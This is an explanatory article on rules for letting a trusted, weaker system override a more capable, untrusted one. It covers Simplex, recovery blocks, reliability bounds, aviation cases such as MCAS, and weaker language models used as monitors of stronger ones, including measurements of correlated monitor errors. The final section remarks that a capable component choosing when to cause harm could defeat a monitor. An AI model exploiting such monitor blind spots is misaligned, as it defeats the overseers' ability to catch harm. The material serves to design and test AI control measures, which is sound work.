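# Designing rules for when a trusted, weaker system overrides a more capable, untrusted one

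## The two components, the switch and four kinds of rule

Engineers often have two components that can do the same job, a complex one that does it well and a simple one that does it less well but whose behaviour they understand thoroughly. They can install both and add a rule that decides, moment by moment or task by task, which one acts. Control engineers call this arrangement run time assurance or the Simplex architecture, and software engineers built an earlier form, the recovery block, in the 1970s. Most of the difficulty lies in designing the rule, which must switch to the simple component early enough to prevent harm but not so readily that there is little point in having the complex one.

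An aircraft's main controller might be a neural network that flies well in tests, though nobody can prove what it will do in every situation. A second controller can only roll the wings level and pull up. A small program keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would follow from the aircraft's current position, and hands control to the second controller just before that path would meet the ground.

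US Air Force F-16s already carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot in place of the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A human can also be the backup for an AI pilot. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that AI agents had flown a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. By July 2026, an AI agent was flying an F-16 from a group of converted aircraft, again under human oversight (DARPA, 2026).

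In all these cases, the *capable component*, such as the neural network or the pilot who may lose consciousness, is the part that performs better but that nobody has shown to be safe. The *trusted component* is the weaker part, for which there is good evidence that it will not cause the harm in question. A *monitor* scores or checks the capable component's output or the state of the system, and the *switching rule* uses the result to determine which output takes effect. An *override* occurs when the rule replaces the capable component's output. The *fallback* is what happens next, usually the trusted component's action.

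Here, a system is "trusted" only to avoid one specified harm under stated conditions. There is good evidence that the roll-and-pull manoeuvre prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, but it would be dangerous during aerial refuelling, and the Auto GCAS requirements forbid it then.

The rule can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed failure* is a harmful output that it lets through, and a *needless override* is an override of an output that would have been harmless. *Safety* is how rarely the whole system causes the specified harm. *Usefulness* is how much of the task's value the whole system delivers, measured on the same tasks for every rule being compared. Most rules have settings that trade safety against usefulness. Auto GCAS gives pilots two, a "norm" mode with comfortable margins above the terrain and a "min" mode that permits very low flying with less protection. Plotting usefulness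 and safety at every setting gives the *usefulness–safety curve*.

### Judging and acting are separate jobs

A trusted component can judge what the capable one produces, or act in its place. Designers often speak as though one trusted part did both, and sometimes one does, as with the safety pilot. A sorting example shows why it is better to keep the two jobs separate. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, supposes that a programmer has a fast sorting program too complicated to verify and a verified bubble sort, which is simple but slow. A third piece of code, also verified, lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes on time and passes the check, its answer is used. Otherwise the bubble sort does the work. The output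 is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and the bubble sort guarantees a minimum speed.

The checking code in this example can evaluate a sort very well but cannot perform one. The roll-and-pull manoeuvre has the opposite limitation. It will fly an aircraft out of a dive, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous dive from an intended one, which requires the terrain data and the path prediction.

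A judge can also catch fewer faults than it appears to. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, gives a faster check for a sorting program, which confirms that the list is in order and that its items add up to the same total as before. A faulty program that turned the list 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass. Even a flawless fallback would not help in that case, because the check would not trigger it.

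A system can even do without a trusted fallback if the judge is good enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program proposes escape routes and a monitor checks each one before the vehicle depends on it. If the program fails to find a new safe route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed, which ends in a condition it can safely hold. So evidence that a component is fit to judge is not evidence that it is fit to act, or the reverse, and a designer needs to know which one a given safety argument relies on.

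### Three asymmetries

The arrangement makes sense because the two components differ in performance and in how much evidence there is that they are safe, and because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other.

The difference in evidence usually comes from a difference in complexity. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) defines the standard Simplex design as one in which engineers certify the simple controller and the switch in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified. Certification in commercial aviation demands stringent evidence about any failure more likely than roughly one in a billion flight hours. Learned controllers also change quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team behind the AI-flown F-16 changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.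 Engineers could not repeat a full certification at that pace, but they don't have to if the simple controller and switch are certified, because the case for those two does not depend on what the advanced controller contains.

The complexity that makes the untrusted component hard to verify is also much of the reason it is more capable. Melliar-Smith expected that a flight program simple enough to validate by mathematical proof would be safe but would give a rough ride and burn too much fuel. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) say bluntly in *S3A* that designers do not want unverified controllers but accept them because most controllers that do anything demanding are too complex to verify.

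If either difference is missing, the pairing is probably a mistake. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to ask first whether a simple controller would meet the requirements by itself, and whether they could exhaustively verify the complex one. If either answer is yes, they don't need a switch, which would add cost, more parts that can fail, and more ways for an attacker to get in.

The difference in harm between a missed failure and a needless override is easier to overlook. In a lift, a missed failure means doors closing on a person, while a needless override means somebody takes the stairs, so the designers can tolerate plenty of false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS had to avoid false alarms, even though a missed failure can kill the pilot. They ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", and only then "prevent collisions". A pilot had told researchers that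 a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so a needless override could both interrupt the mission and prevent every later rescue.

To find out how late the automatic manoeuvre could start, the developers had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that the manoeuvre does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground.

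Choosing whichever component succeeds more often ignores how serious each one's failures are. In an invented example, a capable controller and a trusted one each fly 10,000 drone deliveries. The capable one makes 9,900 on time and 98 late, and crashes twice. The trusted one makes 9,500 on time and 500 late, and never crashes. The capable controller has the higher share of on-time deliveries, 99% to 95%. But if a crash is as bad as 1,000 late deliveries, the capable controller's errors are equivalent to 2,098 late deliveries and the trusted one's to 500, so the trusted controller is better by this measure.

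Weighting the average by cost fixes the arithmetic but leaves two problems. First, the calculation needs a crash rate, and the rate of rare disasters is uncertain for an untrusted component. Second, it still picks a single controller for all deliveries. Suppose instead that a monitor flagged 300 of the deliveries, including both that crashed, and the trusted controller flew those 300. At its usual rate, it would be late on about 15. The capable controller would be late on at most 98 of the rest, so the total cost would be at most about 113, far below that of either controller alone. The gain comes from choosing a controller for each delivery. Real monitors are rarely this good, though, and how suspicious a monitor should be depends on the ratio between the two costs.

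### From recovery blocks to Simplex

Brian Randell introduced the recovery block during a project on fault-tolerant software that he began in 1971, according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace its introduction to a 1975 paper. Engineers already knew how to handle a broken part by installing spares. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of the 1975 paper, instead addresses errors left over from the design. A second copy of the same program is useless against these errors because it contains them too.

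A recovery block holds several different programs for one task, together with an acceptance test. The computer runs the preferred program and applies the test to the result. If the program crashes, takes too long or fails the test, the computer restores the relevant data to their earlier values and runs the next program. If every program fails, the error passes to the enclosing block, which tries its own alternatives. Melliar-Smith's report also includes a suggestion from NASA staff, close to the later idea, to keep the original, heavily validated flight program and its acceptance test in place permanently and admit improved versions only as alternatives to be tried before it.

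Simplex grew out of the same worry about improvements. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to install new control software without stopping. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, does not work for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead backed up the new software with a trusted safety controller. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, and invited audiences to insert any bugs they liked into the control program.

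The monitor in Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still handle the state a command would lead to, whereas the recovery block's monitor checks whether a result is correct. Sha chose this test because a program can check whether a list is in order, but often can't check whether a steering command is correct, and an aircraft that has moved can't be restored to its earlier position. The switch lets through any command that passes the test, even one of unknown quality. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller is sophisticated and gives optimised flight, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range in which the secondary one could fly it stably.

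Later work used Simplex more broadly. Crenshaw (2008) treated it as a general technique for combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. Mohan and colleagues, motivated by the Stuxnet worm's sabotage of industrial machinery, applied it to controllers that an attacker has taken over. AI safety researchers propose the same pairing for language models, with a weaker trusted model watching or replacing a stronger one that is not yet trusted.

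### Choosing a kind of rule

The best rule for a system depends mainly on how harm occurs and what the designer can credibly estimate. If a bad output on one task does not affect the next task, and the monitor gives each output a usable suspicion score, a threshold on that score is enough.

In many physical systems, by contrast, harm can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no braking can save it. The danger built up over a series of actions, any one of which might have looked innocent. The car's safety depends on whether it is in a *recoverable state*, meaning a state from which the fallback would keep the system safe from then on if it took over now.

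In other settings, no single loss is a disaster, but the total could be. A shop trying out a new pricing program might accept earning slightly less than its old program would have earned, as long as the total shortfall stays within a limit. The old program's policy is then the *baseline* against which the shop measures its losses. Sometimes nobody has reliable probabilities, and the designer can only limit how bad the result could be, whatever the capable component does.

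| Situation | Kind of rule | The fallback takes over when | The designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions with a usable suspicion score | Suspicion threshold | the score passes a set level | a score that tends to be higher for harmful outputs |
| Harm that builds up through a physical or other state | Recoverability check | the next action could lead out of the recoverable states | a model of what the fallback can rescue |
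| Tolerable losses that add up | Loss budget | a further loss could exceed the agreed margin below the baseline | an estimate of what the baseline would have earned |
| No believable probabilities | Worst-case bound | continuing could break a guarantee that must hold whatever happens | a performance guarantee for the trusted component |

Some systems belong in more than one row. A delivery drone has to stay in recoverable states while it flies, and its operator may also set a budget for late parcels. It seems wise to settle the rule for recoverable states first, because a threshold can work correctly on each command and still let the drone drift into a position from which no fallback can recover it. A badly chosen budget for late parcels costs money, but the operator can see the loss.

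## Checking how much protection the trusted component gives

All four kinds of rule rely on the trusted component to work when the capable one fails. The two components' failures usually aren't independent, so the protection can't be calculated by multiplying their failure rates. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses, they would fail together once in a million uses only if their failures were independent.

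Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show what a designer can safely multiply instead. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs shutting down). The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

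### Why failure rates do not multiply

Demands that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each component independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each component then fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail together on a hundredth of the hard demands, or one demand in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

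In general, the probability that both fail is pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB), where pfdA and pfdB are the two components' overall probabilities of failure on demand. θA and θB are their probabilities of failure on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how much these rise and fall together across demands. In the example, the product contributes 0.000001 and the covariance 0.000099. Designers can estimate pfdA and pfdB by testing each component separately, but they rarely know the covariance.

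The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, working from the same specification without communicating. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 acceptable versions, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents worked from.

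Redundancy still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions and took the majority answer. A single version failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three on 131. But 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures in the test, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 each, slightly worse than a typical single version. A designer who knew only the overall average could not tell which kind of group they had.

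### Multiplying by the chance of a flaw

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering how likely the simple component is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A component is imperfect if there is at least one demand on which it would fail in the critical way. If pB is the probability that the simple component is imperfect, and pA is the probability that the complex component fails on a random demand, then the probability that both fail is at most pA × pB.

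To prove this, Littlewood and Rushby divide the possibilities into four cases, according to whether the complex component succeeds or fails and whether the simple one is perfect or imperfect. The system is safe if the complex component succeeds or the simple one is perfect, which leaves only the case in which the complex component fails and the simple one is imperfect. For that case they assume the worst, that an imperfect simple component fails every time the complex one does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that the complex component fails on this demand and the simple one is imperfect.

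For given values of pA and pB, those two events are independent. Whether the simple component contains a flaw doesn't change from one demand to the next, so it has no bearing on whether the next demand will be a hard one. Failures of the two components, by contrast, can be correlated because both depend on the demand. Nobody has to measure how often these failures coincide, because the worst-case assumption is that a flawed simple component fails whenever the complex one does.

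If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This is an average over two possibilities, so the system won't necessarily fail at that rate in the long run. There is a 99% chance that the simple component is perfect and the two components never fail together, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw, in which case the system might fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. If a manufacturer installs the same design in 500 plants, either all of them have the flaw or none does.

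Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two can be linked. If the complex component fails a test, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do and built the same misunderstanding into the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability C to something common to both components being wrong, and assume that the system is certain to fail in that case. The bound becomes roughly C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities.

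They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the lowest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With the figures above, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which is C. If engineers improved both components until PA and PB were each 10⁻⁴, their product would fall a thousandfold, but the total would only halve.

### The risk of a monitored system

At Sizewell B, either system can act at any time. In a system with a switching rule, the capable component normally runs everything and a monitor raises an alarm when it detects unsafe behaviour. For this arrangement Littlewood and Rushby count failures per hour instead of per demand, and they add the cost of needless overrides:

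risk per unit time ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2|np × PB2)

The first half covers missed failures and the second half covers needless overrides. The symbols have the following meanings:

- c1 and c2 are the costs of the worst consequences of a missed failure and of a needless override.
- FA is the rate at which the capable component violates the safety requirement.
- PB1 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss such a violation.
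- M1 is the rate of missed failures due to parts that the capable component and the monitor share, such as a sensor.
- PB2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it raise a needless alarm.
- FB2|np is the rate at which it raises needless alarms if it has such a flaw ("np" stands for "not perfect").
- M2 is the rate of needless overrides due to shared parts.

Suppose the capable component alone would cause harm at a rate (FA) of 10⁻³ per hour, or about once in 1,000 hours, and the probability that the monitor is flawed (PB1) is 10⁻³. If the two share nothing, adding the monitor lowers the bound on the rate of harm to once in a million hours. If both read the same sensor, and it misleads both of them at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the bound rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 91,000 hours. The sensor accounts for 91% of that total, so making it ten times more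 reliable would reduce the total by 82%, while making the monitor ten times less likely to be flawed would reduce it by only 8%.

The two halves of the formula need separate evidence. A monitor that raised the alarm constantly would have a PB1 of zero, because it could never miss a failure, but it would be useless. Littlewood and Rushby point out that even a modest PB1 helps a great deal, because it multiplies a failure rate that is already low. Needless overrides, however, are a new risk the monitor introduces. They suggest that PB2 may need to be about 10⁻⁶ if such an override is dangerous. A value nearer 10⁻³ could be enough if testing also shows that the monitor would rarely raise false alarms even if it were flawed. If the monitor's alarm threshold is adjustable, moving it improves one half of the formula and worsens the other.

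The formula also treats a detected failure as solved, which is correct only if the fallback is safe in the state where it takes over.

### Three cases from aviation

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power in Dutch airspace. A few minutes later, a second engine began to lose power. The crew opened valves that let the engines share fuel, the second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

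The aircraft had plenty of fuel. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces the problem to the computer that controlled the fuel system. Some of its outputs had failed, so fuel stopped flowing from the other tanks into the ones that feed the engines. Failures in its data connections also prevented timely warnings from reaching the crew.

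The aircraft also had a simpler alarm, which responded when the fuel in one of these tanks fell below a fixed volume. The AAIB found that the warning system used this alarm only if it registered both main fuel computers as faulty. At least one still appeared to be working, so the crew never received the simple alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably set this condition to avoid false warnings, because the main computers had more sensor data. If so, an attempt to reduce false warnings made the backup alarm depend on whether the computers it backed up appeared to be working. In the formula, this adds to M1, which lowers the second half.

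The CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* records that safety recommendations after the incident called for low-fuel warnings to be independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor could have triggered an alarm early in the flight and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

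A monitor can also do harm while working as its designers specified. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach. It rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997) attributed the accident to the crew, who let the airspeed drop too far and then used the wrong recovery technique.

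A monitor made the pilots' recovery harder. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the computers driving the main flight displays checked incoming data for changes too fast to be believable. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, the computers reset and tested themselves. This time the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The displays disappeared for two or three seconds, leaving the pilots with only standby instruments "when the situation was at its gravest", in the first officer's words.

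Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if the property it monitors is a poor sign of the danger. A program can perfectly detect roll rates above 40 degrees per second, but how often such a roll rate means faulty data depends on the situation. During a stall, a high roll rate was almost no evidence of faulty data.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious of the three cases. Its automatic Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down while a human pilot was flying. Boeing added MCAS to improve handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. It was in effect an automatic override, although it was not there to catch pilots' mistakes. In the original version, described in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from one of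 the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and all 157 people on board died.

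Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots recognising an unwanted activation and stopping it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. So one faulty sensor both triggered the override and added to the workload of the pilots who were supposed to stop it. One flight earlier, another crew had the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft and landed after switching off the automatic trim, but the safety assessment depended on every crew managing to stop the override.

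The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, approved changes to MCAS that reduce both the rate and the cost of needless overrides. MCAS now uses both sensors, with safeguards against a faulty one activating it, which lowers M2. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes high, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft's pitch with the control column. These two limits lower c2.

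### When the trusted component is a learned model

The product bound is little help to a developer who wants to use a weaker language model to check a stronger one. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a neural network is unlikely to be possibly perfect by itself, because there are so many ways to attack one. If a flaw is certain, pB equals 1. The bound still holds, but it equals pA, the failure rate of the capable component alone, and so reflects no protection from the trusted model.

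*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial solution. It calls a component "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is below ε, a number small enough that the component will probably never fail in service. For a reactor with about two demands a year over 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures. If pB is now the probability that the component is not quasi-perfect, the probability of system failure is at most ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

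The first term contains ε rather than ε × pA because the component's few failures might all occur on demands where the capable system also fails. A quasi-perfect component therefore adds much protection only if ε is well below pA. With pA at 10⁻³, pB at 10⁻² and ε at 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly higher than for a possibly perfect component. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the bound is about ten times higher.

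Testing can provide better evidence of quasi-perfection than of perfection. A component that passes every test might still have a tiny failure rate, so under the most pessimistic assumptions a clean record doesn't raise confidence in perfection. With enough tests, it is evidence against larger failure rates. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor starts with a lower bound of about 22% on the probability of perfection. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the component could still have a 74% chance of not being quasi-perfect. After 10 million, that chance falls to 0.014%. As a rough guide, the number of tests has to be several times 1/ε. The tests also have to resemble the demands the component will meet in use, which is hard to guarantee for a model whose input is another model's output.

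A high confidence level can also leave a lot of risk. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The upper bound on the average probability of system failure is still about 5%, because the remaining doubt could include a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB is below 10⁻¹, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ruling out the very bad cases therefore matters a good deal, and it may be the hardest part of assessing a new kind of learned model.

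### Measuring the errors that models share

If the developer can't show even quasi-perfection, the covariance problem returns, and the only option is to measure how often the two models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

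A monitor can miss many more mistakes when its errors are correlated with those of the model it checks. Suppose a trusted model answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the capable model's. Each question has three wrong options, and the trusted model is wrong on 20% of questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the trusted model would miss a mistake only when it chose the same wrong option by chance, which would happen about 7% of the time. If it were instead wrong on half of the questions the capable model gets wrong, and chose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it would miss 30% of the mistakes, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged.

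Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak trusted model checking a stronger one is also judging a more accurate model, so needless overrides are likely to be a problem as well as missed failures.

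Adding monitors helps less than their number suggests when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to with the formula n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges.

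Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included questions on which they disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Two later measurements are similar. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten judges was worth 3.5. The correlation between errors in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a different family helps but leaves much of the correlation. Panels can still be useful, since the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge.

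A developer might do better to choose models by how differently they behave than by who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how similarly 38 models produce their answers, using only their outputs. This similarity predicted shared failures on ten benchmarks even after allowing for capability, and groups of less similar models agreed less often on the same wrong answer.

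The evidence conflicts on whether better models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that they do, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure. The first study measured whether models choose the same wrong answer, and the second measured whether their programs fail on the same inputs. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a designer most needs a monitor. Applying a correlation from either study to a new pair of models doing a different job would be unwise.

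### Evidence that earns the label "trusted"

A designer who calls a component trusted should be able to produce:

1. A statement of the harm it is supposed to prevent, the conditions in which it can do so, and whether its job is to judge, to act or both.
2. Evidence that fits the claim. For a very simple component, this could be a proof that it satisfies the critical safety property, together with tests that reveal no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for such a component, but a single failure in the final evaluation destroys the claim. For a quasi-perfect component, the designer needs an ε well below the capable component's failure rate and several times 1/ε realistic tests without a failure.
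3. A list of everything the two components share, including sensors, data connections, requirements and training data, with an estimate of how often each could defeat both.
4. Measurements of how well the monitored property indicates the danger, including in extreme but genuine conditions such as the stall on Flight 903.
5. A demonstration that the alarm still takes effect when the capable component is broken but appears healthy, as the fuel computer did on G-VATL.
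6. A separate estimate of the rate and cost of needless overrides. Tests should reproduce the fault that would cause the override, along with its side effects, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out.
7. For a learned monitor, the share of the capable model's actual mistakes that it misses, especially on hard cases. Its general accuracy, or the number of judges on a panel, is no substitute.
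8. Fresh measurements of shared errors after every upgrade. A proof about a simple component remains valid when engineers replace the capable one, but a measured correlation applies only to the pair of models that produced it.

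## Setting a threshold when each decision stands alone

Even a well-tested monitor only supplies a score, so the designer still has to decide what score triggers the fallback. If the outcome of one task has no effect on the next, the designer can set this threshold by comparing two expected losses.

Let L be how much worse it is to let a harmful output through than to override it. Let V be the usefulness lost when the rule overrides an output that would have been harmless. If p is the probability of harm given the score, letting the output through costs p × L on average, and overriding it costs (1 − p) × V. The rule should therefore override when

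p × L > (1 − p) × V

The trusted system should override when p = P(harm | score) exceeds V / (V + L), where V is the value lost by using the fallback and L is the loss from harm. When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the rule is roughly to override when p × L exceeds V.

L and V have to be in the same unit, so the designer must say how many successful tasks it would be worth giving up to prevent one harm. Testing can't answer that. If one harm is as bad as losing 100 successes, and a needless override loses 0.3 of a success on average, the threshold is about a 0.3% chance of harm. The fallback should then replace even an output that is 99.5% likely to be harmless, because a needless override loses so little compared with a harm.

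V can differ between tasks. If the trusted component does routine work nearly as well as the capable one, V is small for that work, and the rule should override the capable component there on weaker suspicion.

### Base rates and the strength of evidence

Developers can rarely measure p directly, but they can measure how often each score appears on harmful outputs and on harmless ones. The ratio of those two frequencies is the score's likelihood ratio. If a score appears on 6% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 3.

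To get from there to p, the designer needs the base rate π, the share of all tasks on which the capable component's output would be harmful. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of harm after seeing the score are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds beforehand, π / (1 − π). Substituting this into the rule gives an equivalent test. Override when

P(score | harm) / P(score | harmless) > (V / L) × (1 − π) / π

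The left side depends only on the monitor, and the right side only on the costs and the base rate. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the evidence needed to justify an override becomes about ten times stronger. If harm also becomes ten times worse, the two changes cancel out. An error in the estimated base rate therefore shifts the threshold as much as a proportionally equal error in the estimated cost of harm. The base rate also depends on the capable component and the work it does, so engineers who upgrade the component should revisit the threshold even if they don't change the monitor.

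### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose a system handles 10,000 tasks. The capable component's output would be harmful on 10 of them, and the trusted component never causes harm. On the other 9,990, the capable component succeeds 90% of the time and the trusted one 60%, so V is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 successes. If one harm is as bad as losing 100 successes, the likelihood ratio required for an override is (0.3 / 100) × (9,990 / 10), or about 3.

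The monitor can use one of three thresholds for flagging an output. At the highest threshold, it flags 1% of harmless outputs and 50% of harmful ones. At the middle threshold, it flags 5% and 80%, and at the lowest, 20% and 95%. The table gives losses relative to an ideal system in which the capable component does everything and never causes harm.

| Rule | Needless overrides | Missed failures | Total loss if a harm costs 100 | Total loss if a harm costs 1,000 |
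|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% false alarms, 50% detection | 100 | 5 | 530 | 5,030 |
| 5% false alarms, 80% detection | 500 | 2 | 350 | 2,150 |
| 20% false alarms, 95% detection | 2,000 | 0.5 | 650 | 1,100 |
| Trusted component alone | 9,990 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If one harm counts as much as 100 successes, the 5% setting is best, cutting the loss to about a third of what it would be with no monitor. Only 8 of its roughly 508 overrides prevent a harm, and the other 98% are needless. Anyone who judged the monitor by the share of its alarms that were correct would probably want to make it less sensitive, which would raise the total loss to 530.

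The choice between two settings depends on the likelihood ratio for the additional overrides. Moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting catches another 30% of the harmful outputs and flags another 4% of the harmless ones. The ratio for those outputs is 7.5, which is above 3, and overriding them saves 300 successes and loses 120. Moving from the 5% setting to the 20% setting catches another 15% of the harmful outputs and flags another 15% of the harmless ones. The ratio for those outputs is 1, so their scores are no evidence of harm, and overriding them saves 150 successes and loses 450. The 20% setting is therefore worse than the 5% setting, even though it catches 95% of all harmful outputs and flags 20% of all harmless ones, an overall ratio of 4.75.

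If one harm is as bad as losing 1,000 successes, the required ratio falls to 0.3 and the 20% setting is best. The estimate of L can still be fairly rough, because the 5% setting is the best of the five options for any L between about 40 and 300, and the 20% setting is best from about 300 to about 4,800. Above that, using the trusted component alone is best.

Changing the base rate has a similar effect. If 100 of 10,000 tasks are harmful and each harm is as bad as losing 100 successes, the required ratio is again about 0.3, and the 20% setting is best. If only one task is harmful, the required ratio is about 30, and the 1% setting is best. All of this assumes that the monitor's detection rate stays the same in use, which may be false if the capable component can choose when to cause harm.

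### Chow's rule and learning to defer

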